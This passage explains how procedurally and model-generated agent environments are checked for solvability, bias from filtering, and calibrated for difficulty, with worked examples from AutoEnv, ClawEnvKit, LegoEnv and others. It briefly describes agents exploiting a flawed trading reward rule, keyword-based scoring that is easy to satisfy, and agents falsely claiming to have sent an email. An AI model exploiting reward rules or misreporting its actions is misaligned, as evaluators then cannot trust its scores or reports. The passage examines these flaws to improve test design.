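The safest method is to build levels so that they are always solvable. Kruskal's algorithm does this for routes through a maze, and Procgen has similar rules for other games. In Climber, the generator adds one platform at a time, always within reach, and leaves out enemies that would make the level unsolvable. In Heist, it places locks and keys so that the level stays solvable. In Jumper, where a rabbit looks for a carrot, it adds irregular ledges to long vertical walls so that the rabbit can climb them, and it never puts two obstacles side by side.

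Guarantees about generated levels cover only the problems the designer anticipated. XLand can adapt a world to a game so that every object and floor named in the goals is present and exposed in the playable area. A cube that a player needs will then be in the world, but the player may still be unable to get it away from an opponent.

A solver can check whether a finished level can be solved. For a maze, breadth-first search is enough. The program marks the start with 0, its open neighbours with 1, their unmarked open neighbours with 2, and so on, until it reaches the goal or has nothing left to mark. If it never reaches the goal, there is no route. Otherwise, the number on the goal is the length of the shortest route, which is useful for setting difficulty.

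If a maze has locked doors, the program has to mark combinations of position and keys held instead of positions alone, because the agent can pass a door only with its key. A maze of 17 by 17 cells with two keys has at most 289 × 4 = 1,156 such combinations, which a computer can search almost instantly.

A solvability check is only as accurate as the solver's model of the rules. Stooke and colleagues represent an XLand landscape as a network of tiles, with a link wherever a player can walk, take a ramp or drop to the next tile. They use the network to measure how complicated a landscape is, but it could also serve as a solvability check. But some of their hand-written tasks require the agent to use objects to reach a higher floor. A solver restricted to the network would classify these tasks as impossible, and a battery filtered this way would never test whether agents can use objects as tools.

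Designers can also let people or agents try the levels. One success proves that a level is solvable, whatever its rules, but failures are much weaker evidence that it is unsolvable. An agent that solves a level in 1 per cent of its attempts has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row. XLand's evolving training set would reject such a world more than a third of the time. These rejections hardly matter in training, but in a test they would remove some of the hardest levels. Human players are a useful second reference. Stooke and colleagues report that people could not solve a small percentage of the evaluation tasks, and that their final agent scored in all the others.

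Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 per cent of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they do not guarantee it. This is good enough for comparing agents that score 60 and 80 per cent. When an agent scores close to 100 per cent, though, nobody can tell whether its last few failures came from its own mistakes or from unsolvable levels. Designers can often test such a belief on a sample. If a solver finds a solution to every one of 300 random levels, the designer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all levels are unsolvable.

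### Discarding unsolvable levels changes the battery

Once a solver has found the bad levels, the obvious next step is to discard them. But settings that often produce unsolvable levels then become rarer in the battery. If a share *q_k* of the generated levels has setting *k*, and the solver discards a fraction *d_k* of them, their share among the remaining levels is

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k\,(1 - d_k)}{\sum_j q_j\,(1 - d_j)}$$

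Suppose a generator places walls at random, so that even a maze without doors can be unsolvable. The designer generates 1,000 mazes without doors and 1,000 with two doors. The solver rejects 5 per cent of the mazes without doors and 40 per cent of those with two. This leaves 950 and 600, so mazes without doors now make up 61 per cent of the set instead of half.

An agent that solves 90 per cent of the solvable door-free mazes and 50 per cent of the solvable two-door mazes would average 70 per cent on an even split, but it averages about 74.5 per cent on the filtered battery, which contains more door-free mazes. The designer can restore the balance by generating mazes until there are 1,000 solvable ones of each kind, or by weighting the two results equally.

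Filtering also changes which two-door mazes remain, so equal numbers solve only part of the problem. The same thing happens with one door in the 3 by 3 maze. The agent starts in cell 1 and looks for the goal in cell 9. The generator puts a door at a random point on the route and a key in one of the other seven cells, chosen at random. The maze is solvable only if the key is on the agent's side of the door.

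| Position of the door | Cells where the key works (of 7) | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 2 | 25% | 13% |
| Between 2 and 5 | 3 | 25% | 20% |
| Between 5 and 6 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Between 6 and 9 | 6 | 25% | 40% |

The solver rejects 13 of the 28 combinations. Among those that remain, the door is three times as likely to be next to the goal as next to the start. A designer who wanted to test how agents deal with a door next to the start would have only about half as many cases as planned, and generating more mazes in the same way would not change the proportions.

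The generator can avoid this by choosing the door first and then putting the key in a random cell on the agent's side. Each door position then keeps its 25 per cent share, and no maze fails. But this changes the distribution of key positions, so the designer still has to decide which distribution the test should use. Restarting Wave Function Collapse after a contradiction also filters levels, though less visibly, because the program never outputs the failed attempts. The designer can measure how strong this effect is by logging the restarts for each setting.

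### Fast simulators in current use

Many recent environments run on graphics processors. *EvoRL* (2025), a framework for combining evolution with reinforcement learning, attributes most of the gain in speed to running a very large number of environments in parallel. XLand-MiniGrid (Nikulin et al., 2024), a set of gridworlds modelled on XLand, uses JAX, a programming library suited to this kind of work. The puzzle benchmark *PuzzleJAX* (2025) also uses JAX, and *Factoriax* (2026) runs a simulator in the style of the factory-building game Factorio on graphics processors.

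*JAXenstein* (2026) implements first-person environments in JAX, with an engine based on the game Wolfenstein 3D. It includes lightweight versions of tasks from older benchmarks and can convert two-dimensional gridworlds into first-person scenes. A researcher could therefore test agents on the same maze from above and in first person, and find out how much of their failure comes from the change of view.

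*PlayTrain* (2026) argues that game engines make an environment's rules and settings difficult to modify, and that many other ways of speeding up simulation work mostly with existing environments that do not output images. It instead has language models write games as ordinary JavaScript programs, which then need their own checks.

Fast simulation makes checking levels by trial much quicker. Testing the 5,400 levels of the maze battery with 100 episodes each, at up to 500 steps per episode, takes at most 270 million steps. At 2,000 steps per second, within the range Cobbe and colleagues give for Procgen on one processor core, that would take about 37 hours. At a million steps per second, it would take less than five minutes.

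Discarding and regenerating levels works less well on parallel hardware. If a processor generates 1,000 of the small door mazes at the same time and replaces the unsolvable ones in each round, a maze needs fewer than two attempts on average, but the whole batch has to wait for the one that needs the most, typically nine or ten. Designers can avoid the delay by generating and checking the levels in advance, or by placing each key on the agent's side of the door so that every maze is solvable on the first attempt.

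## Generating whole environments with language models and checking them

The generators described so far rearrange parts that people have programmed. Kruskal's algorithm, for example, can lay out a new maze but can't add a kind of door that nobody has programmed. A language model can write a game with new rules, or a simulated office with its own mail server and customer records. It can also get the rules wrong, and these errors are harder to find than an unsolvable maze because a newly written game has no existing solver.

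### From a theme to a game

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, start from a theme, such as Connect Four against a simple opponent. A language model expands the theme into a description of the goal, the rules and the rewards, then condenses the description into a specification with a fixed format. Coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and edit programs, turn the specification into three layers of code:

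- The rules layer keeps track of the full state of the world, applies the agent's actions and gives rewards.
- The observation layer determines how much of that state the agent can see, such as the whole board or only the nearest squares.
- The appearance layer turns the visible part into text or images.

The coding agents also write a level generator and a *validator*, a program that checks each level and estimates the highest reward an agent could earn on it. They run the code, read the error messages and make corrections, for up to 40 rounds.

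Every environment then has to pass three filters. First, a simple agent plays for a short time, and the program rejects environments that crash or hang. Second, the level generator produces 15 levels, and the program rejects the environment if the validator approves none of them. Third, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 both play. If GPT-4o-mini consistently gets more reward, the program treats the rewards as close to random and rejects the environment.

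Zhang, Peng and colleagues tried this on 100 themes. The percentages below refer to the environments that reached each filter.

| Themes | Number | Run without errors | Have valid levels | Pass the two-model filter | Cost per theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model alone | 75 | 66 (88.0%) | 64 (97.0%) | 45 (70.3%) | $4.33 |
| Revised after human review | 25 | 24 (96.0%) | 23 (95.8%) | 20 (87.0%) | $3.48 |
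| All | 100 | 90 (90.0%) | 87 (96.7%) | 65 (74.7%) | $4.12 |

The average of $4.12 per environment includes the 35 that failed, so each of the 65 that passed cost about $6.34. Zhang, Peng and colleagues later chose 36 of those 65 for their benchmark.

Of the unreviewed themes, 60 per cent led to a usable environment, compared with 80 per cent of the reviewed ones. The reviewers pointed out what was vague in a theme and the model rewrote it; they did not edit the code. One theme described a dream with strange rooms, where there "might be a special key". After the review, exactly one room held a key, the agent had 40 steps, and the red and blue doors swapped destinations in anti-gravity rooms. With only 25 reviewed themes, a difference of this size could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). But most of the improvement came at the two-model filter, where contradictory rules would be likely to cause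 problems.

The validator can establish little. For the Connect Four environment, it checks the dimensions of the board, the number of pieces and whether a column is still open. Its "target reachability" check only confirms that the game is not over and that some steps remain. None of the checks search for a way to win. Every level starts with an empty board, so the levels differ only in how the opponent plays. In this case, nearly all the variety comes from having many games rather than many levels of one game.

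The validator's estimate of the highest possible reward can also be wrong. In a currency-trading environment, GPT-5 scored 139 per cent of the supposed maximum. The validator had based its estimate on net profit, but the reward rule counted every gain and ignored later losses, so an agent could earn more reward by repeatedly gaining and losing money. Zhang, Peng and colleagues attribute the score to a cautious estimate and see no bug in the environment. But if the environment is meant to test profitable trading, the reward rule is flawed, and agents can exploit it.

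### From a request to an office task

In *ClawEnvKit*, an environment consists of an instruction, a set of tools and a scoring rule. The system mostly builds tasks on 15 existing *mock services* rather than writing new worlds. These services simulate email, calendars, customer databases and similar software.

A parser first splits the user's request into the services it needs and a list of actions, objects and constraints. A request to schedule a meeting and notify people might become "create an event", "send an email" and "do not delete existing events". A generator then writes the instruction, selects the tools, fills the services with invented data and writes the scoring rule. Finally, a validator runs three kinds of check:

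- A program looks for structural errors, such as tools that do not exist or a safety rule that forbids an action the scoring requires.
- Another program confirms that every action, object and constraint from the request appears in the task.
- A single call to a language model asks whether the task is possible.

If a check fails, the system tries again, up to three times, before it gives up on the task.

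In one of the resulting tasks, the agent must look through a week's calendar, find the events with attendees from outside the company, look up those people and email each of them a reminder. The services log every call they receive. The agent earns 40 per cent of the completion score for three logged actions (listing events, searching contacts and sending an email) and 20 per cent for mentioning the right names. A language model awards the other 40 per cent for the quality of the summary and the emails. If the agent deletes an event, it scores zero for the whole task.

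The overall score for a task is

$$R = s\left(0.8\sum_i w_i c_i + 0.2\,r\right)$$

where *s* is 0 if the agent broke a safety rule and 1 otherwise, *c_i* is the result of check *i*, *w_i* is its weight, and *r* is the share of simulated errors from which the agent recovered. The services return such errors on a quarter of calls. Every model and every agent program in the published results has an average *r* of 100 per cent, so this part of the formula did nothing to separate them. If no errors occur, *r* is 1 by default, and an agent that does nothing at all therefore gets at least 0.2.

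The log records actual calls, so an agent that falsely claims to have sent an email gets no credit from the log checks. Other checks are easier to satisfy. In a task about repairing a damaged database, 45 per cent of the completion score depends on whether words such as "journal" and "checkpoint" appear in the agent's report, and only 5 per cent on whether the repaired file exists.

The 1,040 environments took 18 hours and about $80 to generate, or about one minute and eight cents each. An AutoEnv environment costs roughly 80 times as much, but it is a new program of about 470 lines, while most ClawEnvKit environments reuse the same services. The 1,040 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because ClawEnvKit identified the services used by each of the 104 tasks in Claw-Eval, a human-written benchmark, and generated ten new tasks for each.

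### Who judged ClawEnvKit's tasks

The published comparison of ClawEnvKit with Claw-Eval uses three measures, none of which involves human raters. *Validity* is the share of tasks that pass the structural checks, and ClawEnvKit reaches 100 per cent because it discards tasks that fail. A language model rated the tasks on the other two measures. *Coherence*, rated from 0 to 1, is how well the instruction, tools and scoring fit together, and the generated tasks scored 0.59 against 0.51 for the human-written ones. *Clarity* is rated from 1 to 5, and the generated tasks scored 3.54 against 3.38.

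These small differences are weak evidence that the generated tasks are as good as Claw-Eval's. *ClawEnvKit* attributes the gap in coherence to the format. The judge could read the scoring rules of the generated tasks, whereas Claw-Eval's rules are in program code that the judge did not see. A score of 0.59 is also not high in absolute terms.

ClawEnvKit's developers inspected by hand 52 attempts in which an agent made at least ten calls but scored below 0.4. They found no case in which the scoring had punished a valid solution, and in 43 of the 52 the agent had used a wrong parameter name. This is useful evidence that the scoring is not overly strict, but the inspection left out attempts that scored well without deserving to and impossible tasks that agents abandoned before making ten calls.

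The paper also reports that scores on the full set and on a 104-task version differ by less than 2 per cent for every model, and presents this as evidence that generation can scale without losing quality. But its own results contradict this, since MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full set and 51.4 on the 104-task version. Close agreement would be weak evidence anyway, because both sets come from the same generator.

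### Filtering by the expected ranking

AutoEnv's two-model filter rejected 22 environments, more than the other two filters combined. The check is sensible, since a weaker model should not keep winning if rewards depend on skill, but it catches only some of the random environments. If rewards are pure chance, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, wins about half the time, so a filter that rejects an environment after one such win passes the other half. If the filter rejects only after GPT-4o-mini wins three independent comparisons in a row, it passes about seven out of eight random environments.

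The filter can also reject sound environments. A stronger model might do worse because it relies on a misleading description (some AutoEnv environments deliberately reverse the meanings of words), or because it makes long plans in a game that rewards quick reactions. Suppose the weaker model is better in 30 out of 100 sound environments. A filter that compares the two models without error removes all 30, and the stronger model wins in every environment that remains. The battery then also lacks the environments in which a third model with the same strengths as the weaker one would have done well.

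In AutoEnv's published results, the two models used for filtering, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, average 34 and 12 per cent. The filter alone probably does not explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks higher. If the rejected quarter of the environments had favoured GPT-4o-mini as strongly as the rest favour DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 would still have led by about 11 points instead of 22. But the size of the gap is not independent evidence about the two models, because the filter used them to select the environments. The filter also let through an environment about completing patterns in which GPT-4o-mini scored 41 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 24.

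A designer can check for random rewards without ranking the models under test, for example by comparing a competent agent with a program that picks actions at random. If the agent does no better, either the rewards do not depend on skill or the environment is too hard for that agent, and the designer has to find out which.

### When a language model checks the work

A language model used as a checker can detect that an instruction makes no sense, which a structural check cannot do. But it may miss the same mistakes that the generator makes. For example, a generated task might tell the agent to email Anna Lee when the address book contains two people with that name. If the checker also treats names as unique, it will approve the task.

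The share of faulty environments that remain after a check is

$$f' = \frac{f\,m}{f\,m + (1-f)(1-r)}$$

where *f* is the share that was faulty before, *m* is the fraction of faulty environments that the checker misses, and *r* is here the fraction of sound ones that it wrongly rejects. If 30 per cent are faulty and the checker never rejects a sound one, missing 10 per cent of the faults leaves 4 per cent of the set faulty. Missing half of them leaves 18 per cent. The value of *m* that matters is the miss rate on this particular generator's mistakes, which can be much higher than on faults that someone planted to test the checker.

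*Agent-World* (2026) describes a system where this risk is especially clear because one model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds the environments, writes the tasks, the code and the scoring criteria, and later diagnoses why agents fail.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, compared several kinds of checking on the same 500 websites. They had a language model generate the websites, which covered areas such as banking and healthcare. They counted a task as feasible if at least one sequence of actions completed it within a fixed limit, and they also had people attempt the tasks.

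| Checking method | Feasible tasks | Human success rate | Minutes per website |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 checker | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Majority of five GPT-4 answers | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| General-purpose team of checking agents | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
| Specialised checks with targeted repairs | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

Fixed rules that looked for broken links and mismatched data helped very little, and people did worse on those websites than on the unchecked ones. Asking the same model five times helped more, since a majority vote corrects occasional slips, but not mistakes the model makes every time. The specialised method keeps repairing a website until every task has a working sequence of actions, which directly targets the first measure, so the human success rate is the more independent comparison. Current models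 would presumably find more faults than GPT-4 did, but the environments they write are also more complicated to check.

People cannot easily check by hand what automatic tests miss. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a collection of 5,018 environments with 255,375 tools, all of which had passed automatic tests. Inspecting each tool for one minute would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

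### Code that runs can still be wrong

The most basic automatic test is to run the code. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this test throughout a pipeline that made 1,000 environments, such as online shops and travel services, for about 57 cents each. A language model invents a scenario and ten tasks that users might want to do. It then designs a database to support those tasks, fills it with data and writes the tools. After each step that produces code, the system runs the code and returns any error messages to the model, which can try again up to five times.

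The model rarely needed a second attempt, but passing these tests did not mean that the environments were correct. In a sample of 100 environments, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83 per cent. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs, such as a missing value. GPT-5.1 classed 14.0 per cent of the tasks as completely blocked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classed 11.5 per cent that way.

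Wang and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding whether an agent had succeeded: a program that checked the database before and after, a language model that read the agent's actions, and a combination in which the language model also received the program's findings. They used each method to train agents, and the combination worked best. With it, the mid-sized agent scored 65.9 on a benchmark of tool use, compared with 60.0 for the program alone and 55.5 for the language model alone. However, when GPT-5.1 used the combined method to judge each of 100 attempts five times, its verdicts were inconsistent on 9 per cent of them.

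### Proving that a task has a solution

A stricter check requires a *reference solution*, a sequence of actions that completes the task. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) applies this check to tasks in which an agent types commands into a terminal. The model writes the task, a solution and the tests together, and the system keeps the task only if the solution passes. *AutoGym* (2026) instead fixes the valid solutions and the success criteria first, then builds an environment around them.

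Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LegoEnv*, use the most thorough version. Suppose the task is to pay all invoices over 10,000, but only those with an approval. The scoring program needs a positive check, that invoice A (approved) is paid, and a negative check, that invoice B (not approved) is unpaid. The system accepts the environment only if these conditions hold:

1. At the start, the positive check fails and the negative check passes.
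2. After the reference solution, both checks pass.
3. If the system leaves out the step that pays invoice A, the positive check fails.
4. Some possible state, such as one in which invoice B is paid, makes the negative check fail.
5. A reset restores the original state.

Together, these conditions rule out tasks that are already complete, checks that nothing can satisfy and checks that always pass. Jiang and colleagues accepted 4,662 environments in one round of this process. They then had a capable agent, Qwen3.8-27B, attempt each one eight times. It failed all eight attempts in 1,324 of them, or 28 per cent.

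Jiang and colleagues had another agent diagnose the 1,324 failures, and it found that only a quarter were sound environments that Qwen3.8-27B could not solve. In 52 per cent, the scoring program required something that neither the instruction nor the business rules mentioned. In the other 23 per cent, the environment lacked a record or tool that the task needed, or contained inconsistent data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the unsolved tasks in their own environments were hard ones, after each of three agents failed throughout training on between 24 and 28 per cent of the tasks.

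The reference solution did not reveal the unstated requirements because the same model wrote both the solution and the scoring program. If the program checks for a payment note reading "Q3" and the reference solution includes that note, the solution passes, but an agent that has only the instruction has no reason to add the note. Running the solution proves that the task is possible for someone who knows the answer, but not that the instruction gives enough information to complete it.

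A language model made the diagnosis, but the results of the repairs support it. Of the 997 environments that Jiang and colleagues repaired, 777 became solvable, although some repairs may simply have made the task easier. Before the repairs, about 21 per cent of the accepted environments were faulty, so an agent with perfect judgement could have scored below 80 per cent when tested on them. Almost all the faults came from 33 underlying causes, such as an ambiguous instruction to the model that built the environments.

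Of the environments that no agent could solve, almost a thousand were faulty, but 327 were sound and were the hardest in the set. Jiang and colleagues repaired the faulty environments and left the hard ones unchanged. This is also the right policy for a test, because deleting every unsolved task would remove the hardest sound ones, while keeping them all as they are would leave in the faulty ones.

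### Starting from real software

Designers can also reduce the amount a model has to invent. *ClawEnvKit* lists several systems that do this to different degrees. In its summary, SWE-smith introduces bugs into real software projects and uses the projects' tests to select suitable tasks. R2E-Gym builds coding environments by similarly collecting and filtering data. RandomWorld procedurally generates tools and tasks, and Endless Terminals procedurally generates command-line tasks without human annotation. A real project comes with code people have used and tests someone else wrote, so the model creating the task does not have to define success from scratch.

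LegoEnv builds new environments by recombining applications from open-source programs, records from public datasets and tasks from published descriptions of office procedures. To measure how much the real material matters, Jiang and colleagues replaced one part at a time with model-generated text or data, then trained the same agent on 885 successful attempts from each version. On a separate benchmark of office work, the agent scored 30.3 per cent after training with real material, 28.0 per cent with generated data and 27.3 per cent with generated tasks. They trained only one agent per version, so differences of this size are suggestive at best.

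The change in the tasks is more informative for test builders. Among 3,471 task components, the number that required the agent to create a record rose from 51 to 371 when a model invented them. The number that required deleting or archiving a row rose from 11 to 332, while the number that required replying to or updating a help-desk request fell from 302 to 34. The model had the same list of permitted operations in both cases, but it produced more generic database work and less of the work described in the published office procedures. A battery of such tasks would mostly measure how well agents edit databases, even if every task worked.

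### Games that a model invents

For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted games that language models could not have memorised, so they had OpenAI's o1 model invent 1,000 two-player games and write a rulebook and a program for each. In one game, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, but a composite also gives points to the opponent.

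The first filters removed games that crashed, did not end or had enormous numbers of possible moves. Verma and colleagues then trained an agent on each remaining game by having it play against itself, and saved copies at four points in training. They kept a game only if one copy beat another in more than 80 per cent of matches. The losing copy became the opponent for the language models. Of the 1,000 games generated, 126 survived. Generating all 1,000 cost $1,162, or about $9.22 per surviving game.

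Like AutoEnv's two-model filter, the last filter is meant to remove games in which skill makes little difference. But it compares copies of a single learner that is not in the final test, so it does not assume a ranking of the language models in advance. It also proves that each opponent can be beaten.

The filters still shifted the mix of tasks, as discarding unsolvable mazes can. Games about numbers rose from 20.3 per cent of the original set to 36.7 per cent of the games that passed, while combat games fell from 31.1 to 9.4 per cent. Verma and colleagues suspect that number games are easier to program correctly and that winning and losing are harder to define in combat games.

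Verma and colleagues also played ten of the surviving games themselves and found that the programs matched the rulebooks. This is encouraging, but a sample of ten with no faults is still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The choice of generator makes a large difference. When GPT-4o invented 1,000 games, only ten survived, and eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe. The generator may also have an advantage in its own games. In the 2025 results, o1 won 36 per cent of its matches, DeepSeek-R1 33 per cent and o3-mini 31 per cent, with margins of error of five to six points, so the data don't show whether o1 benefited from having written the rules. A designer could test this by having several models invent games and comparing each model's results on its own games and on the other models' games.

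## Setting and calibrating difficulty

Even a level that works perfectly is useless for comparing agents if all of them solve it or none do, because it adds the same amount to every score. A designer therefore wants most levels to be neither too easy nor too hard for the agents being tested, and needs a way to tell how hard a level is.

### Hard levels and hard distributions

Difficulty can be a property of one level or of a distribution of levels. Procgen's easy and hard settings fix only the difficulty of the distribution, and Cobbe and colleagues tuned the games by how fast agents learn. A standard agent makes significant progress within 200 million training steps, and the easy setting needs about an eighth of the computing resources. "Hard" in Procgen therefore largely means "slow to learn", which need not match how often a trained agent fails. For example, a game may take long to learn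 because early rewards are rare, but be easy once an agent has learned it.

An average score also doesn't show how difficulty varies across levels. An agent could score 50 per cent on one battery by always solving half of the levels and never solving the rest, and 50 per cent on another by solving each level in half of its attempts. A slightly better agent would probably score higher on the second battery but might not on the first, because the unsolved levels could be much too hard for it. Researchers have to record several attempts at each level to tell these cases apart.

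### Measuring difficulty from a level's structure

The easiest measures to compute use only the level itself, before any agent has played it. For a maze, the obvious measure is the length of the shortest route to the goal. Stooke and colleagues describe an XLand landscape by the shortest paths between every pair of tiles, so that the result covers the whole landscape rather than one route.

They also use *resistance distance*, which takes alternative routes into account. It is the electrical resistance there would be between two tiles if every link between neighbouring tiles were a one-ohm wire. Two parallel routes conduct better than one, so the distance falls when there is more than one route.

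In the 3 by 3 maze from Kruskal's algorithm, the route from cell 1 to cell 9 runs through cells 2, 5 and 6 and takes four steps. The maze has no loops, so the resistance distance is also 4. Removing the wall between cells 5 and 8 gives the agent a second two-step route from 5 to 9, through 8 instead of 6. These two parallel routes have a combined resistance of 1, compared with 2 for the single route, so the resistance distance from start to goal falls to 3. The shortest route still takes four steps.

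Dead ends don't change either of these numbers, but they greatly affect how some agents perform. In the original maze, a wall-follower that starts in cell 1 facing cell 2 reaches the goal in six steps if it follows the left wall, which takes it into the dead end at cell 3, and in eight if it follows the right wall, which takes it through cells 4 and 7 first. In any maze without loops, the number of steps a wall-follower takes is the length of the route plus two for every cell in the dead ends on the side it follows. A long route with few branches can therefore be easier for a wall-follower than a short route with many.

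For games, Stooke and colleagues define *exploration difficulty* as the share of possible combinations of true and false predicates in which no player gets a reward:

$$\kappa(G) = \frac{\text{combinations that reward nobody}}{\text{all possible combinations}}$$

In a simple game, Anna has to hold the yellow sphere and Ben has to be near the yellow pyramid. These two predicates allow four combinations, and only one rewards nobody, so κ is 1/4. Rock-paper-scissors also has a κ of 1/4. Each player can hold one of three spheres or nothing, which makes 16 combinations, and nobody gets a reward in the four where both hold the same colour or both hold nothing. Yet of these two games, only rock-paper-scissors requires a player to watch an opponent and respond. Hide and seek has a κ of 0, because the seeker either sees the hider or does not, so one player always gets a reward.

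The measure gives the chance that nobody gets a reward if all combinations are equally likely, which they are not in a real episode. A player who moves at random may never pick up a sphere on the far side of the landscape, whatever the value of κ.

### Calibrating difficulty from agents' results

Designers can also estimate a level's difficulty from agents' results on it. The raw success rate is a poor guide because it depends on how capable those agents are. A level that 80 per cent of strong agents solve may be harder than one that 60 per cent of weak agents solve.

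The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, deals with this by placing agents and levels on the same scale. The probability that an agent with ability *θ* solves a level with difficulty *b* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

If ability and difficulty are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with ability 1 solves a level of difficulty 0 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and a level of difficulty 2 with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every level. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere, for example at the average difficulty.

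To fit the model, a program finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Strong and weak agents can both help to estimate how far apart two levels are in difficulty. An agent with ability 1 playing the two levels above solves only the easier one 53 per cent of the time and only the harder one 7 per cent of the time. For an agent with ability −1, the figures are about 26 and 3.5 per cent. The ratio is e² ≈ 7.4 in both cases, so both agents lead to the same estimate of the gap.

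Difficulty estimates are most precise for levels near an agent's ability. If the abilities are known, 100 independent attempts at a level that agents solve half of the time estimate its difficulty with a standard error of about 0.2. If agents succeed 98 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 0.7. A level that nobody solves has no finite estimate, so the designer still needs a solver to distinguish a very hard level from an unsolvable one.

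Repeated attempts by one agent may also provide less information than expected. In Procgen, the same actions on the same level always have the same result, so an agent that chooses actions without randomness would repeat one episode 100 times. Designers can instead use many different agents, including copies saved at different points in training. For the maze battery, it would be sensible to first estimate one difficulty for each of the nine combinations of size and doors, then check how much mazes within a combination differ in difficulty.

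### When agents find different levels hard

The Rasch model only works if all agents find roughly the same levels hard. Two pass-or-fail environments from AutoEnv, ShadowPuppet and WarehousePuzzle, show how badly this can fail. Zhang, Peng and colleagues report these success rates:

| Model | ShadowPuppet | WarehousePuzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 90% |

Under the Rasch model, the difference in difficulty between the two environments should be the same for Gemini and GPT-5. But WarehousePuzzle is 0.7 units harder than the other environment based on Gemini's results, and 4.4 units easier based on GPT-5's. Each percentage comes from only about 30 attempts, but a disagreement this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A single difficulty rating for each environment would therefore be inaccurate for at least one of the two models.

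Left-handed and right-handed wall-followers would also differ in which mazes are easy for them. If a designer calibrated the maze battery on left-handed wall-followers, mazes with all their dead ends on the right would count as easy, and a right-handed wall-follower would seem to fail at easy mazes.

Designers can look for this problem by calibrating with several kinds of agent separately and comparing the difficulty estimates. If the estimates agree, one scale is enough. Otherwise, the designer can use a separate scale for each family of tasks, such as long routes and locked doors. Discarding the levels on which the groups disagree would improve the model's fit, but it would also remove the evidence of how the agents differ.

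### Generators that search for an agent's weaknesses

Some generators adjust difficulty automatically by searching for levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study such generators as a way to train agents that do not pick up proxy goals. The regret of policy *π* on level *c* is the best return that any policy could expect there, minus the return that *π* can expect:

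$$G(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', c) - R(\pi, c)$$

An unsolvable maze has zero regret because no policy could do better, and so does a maze the agent has mastered. Regret is high only where the agent does badly and another policy could do well. A generator that selected mazes only for low scores would produce unsolvable ones.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate the regret:

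- PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains one network to build levels and two agents to play them. The estimate is the second agent's return minus the first's. If they get 0.9 and 0.2 on a maze, the estimated regret is 0.7, and the level builder is rewarded for making this number large. If both agents fail, the estimate is zero even if the maze is solvable, so weaknesses that they share stay hidden.
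- Prioritised level replay, which Jiang and colleagues developed in 2021, uses an ordinary random generator. It stores the levels that seem to have the highest regret and makes the agent play them more often. One way to estimate regret is to compare the agent's best return on a level so far with the return it now expects.
- ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the new versions that have high regret. Simple rooms can develop into complicated mazes this way.

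Such a generator is useful for finding failures, but its scores are not comparable between agents. Suppose two agents each solve 50 per cent of the mazes that a generator found for them. If the first agent's mazes have difficulty 2 and the second's have difficulty 0, the Rasch model puts their abilities at 2 and 0. The first agent would then solve about 88 per cent of the second agent's mazes, and the second would solve about 12 per cent of the first's.

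To put the agents on a common scale, the designer can include a fixed set of mazes that every agent plays. This relies on the same mazes being hard for all agents, but the generator searches for mazes that are unusually hard for one agent. That agent's estimated ability will then be too low, because the other agents' results make those mazes seem easier than they are for that agent. A simpler solution is to pool the mazes found for all agents, have every agent play the whole pool in new runs, and report each agent's results on its own mazes separately.

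### Reversed meanings in AutoEnv

A setting meant to make tasks harder may also change something else. In 8 of the 36 environments in AutoEnv's benchmark, words have counterintuitive meanings, so that poison might restore health and water reduce it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues expected lower scores in these environments, but the seven models tested averaged 40.69 per cent in them and 34.86 per cent in the 28 ordinary ones, with six of the seven scoring higher when meanings were reversed.

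The two groups have no games in common, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Average scores in the eight reversed environments range from 9 per cent in one about detecting danger to 79 per cent in one about matching patterns. With so few games and such a wide range, the average of 40.69 has a standard error of about nine points, which is larger than the difference between the groups.

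To isolate the effect, Zhang, Peng and colleagues reversed what the agent saw in three ordinary environments, meaning to keep the underlying rules the same. They tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Environment | What they reversed | Original score | Score after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FieldDetection | Displayed strength of a field | 40.00% | 26.67% |
| GridNavigation | Symbols for walls and open floor | 53.33% | 0.00% |
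| PatternCompletion | Displayed colour values | 32.40% | 8.62% |

The scores fell by 69 per cent on average. In GridNavigation, Gemini inferred from its moves that it could walk on the supposed walls, but it searched too inefficiently to find the treasure. In PatternCompletion, it kept writing colour 15 instead of 0, despite repeated error messages.

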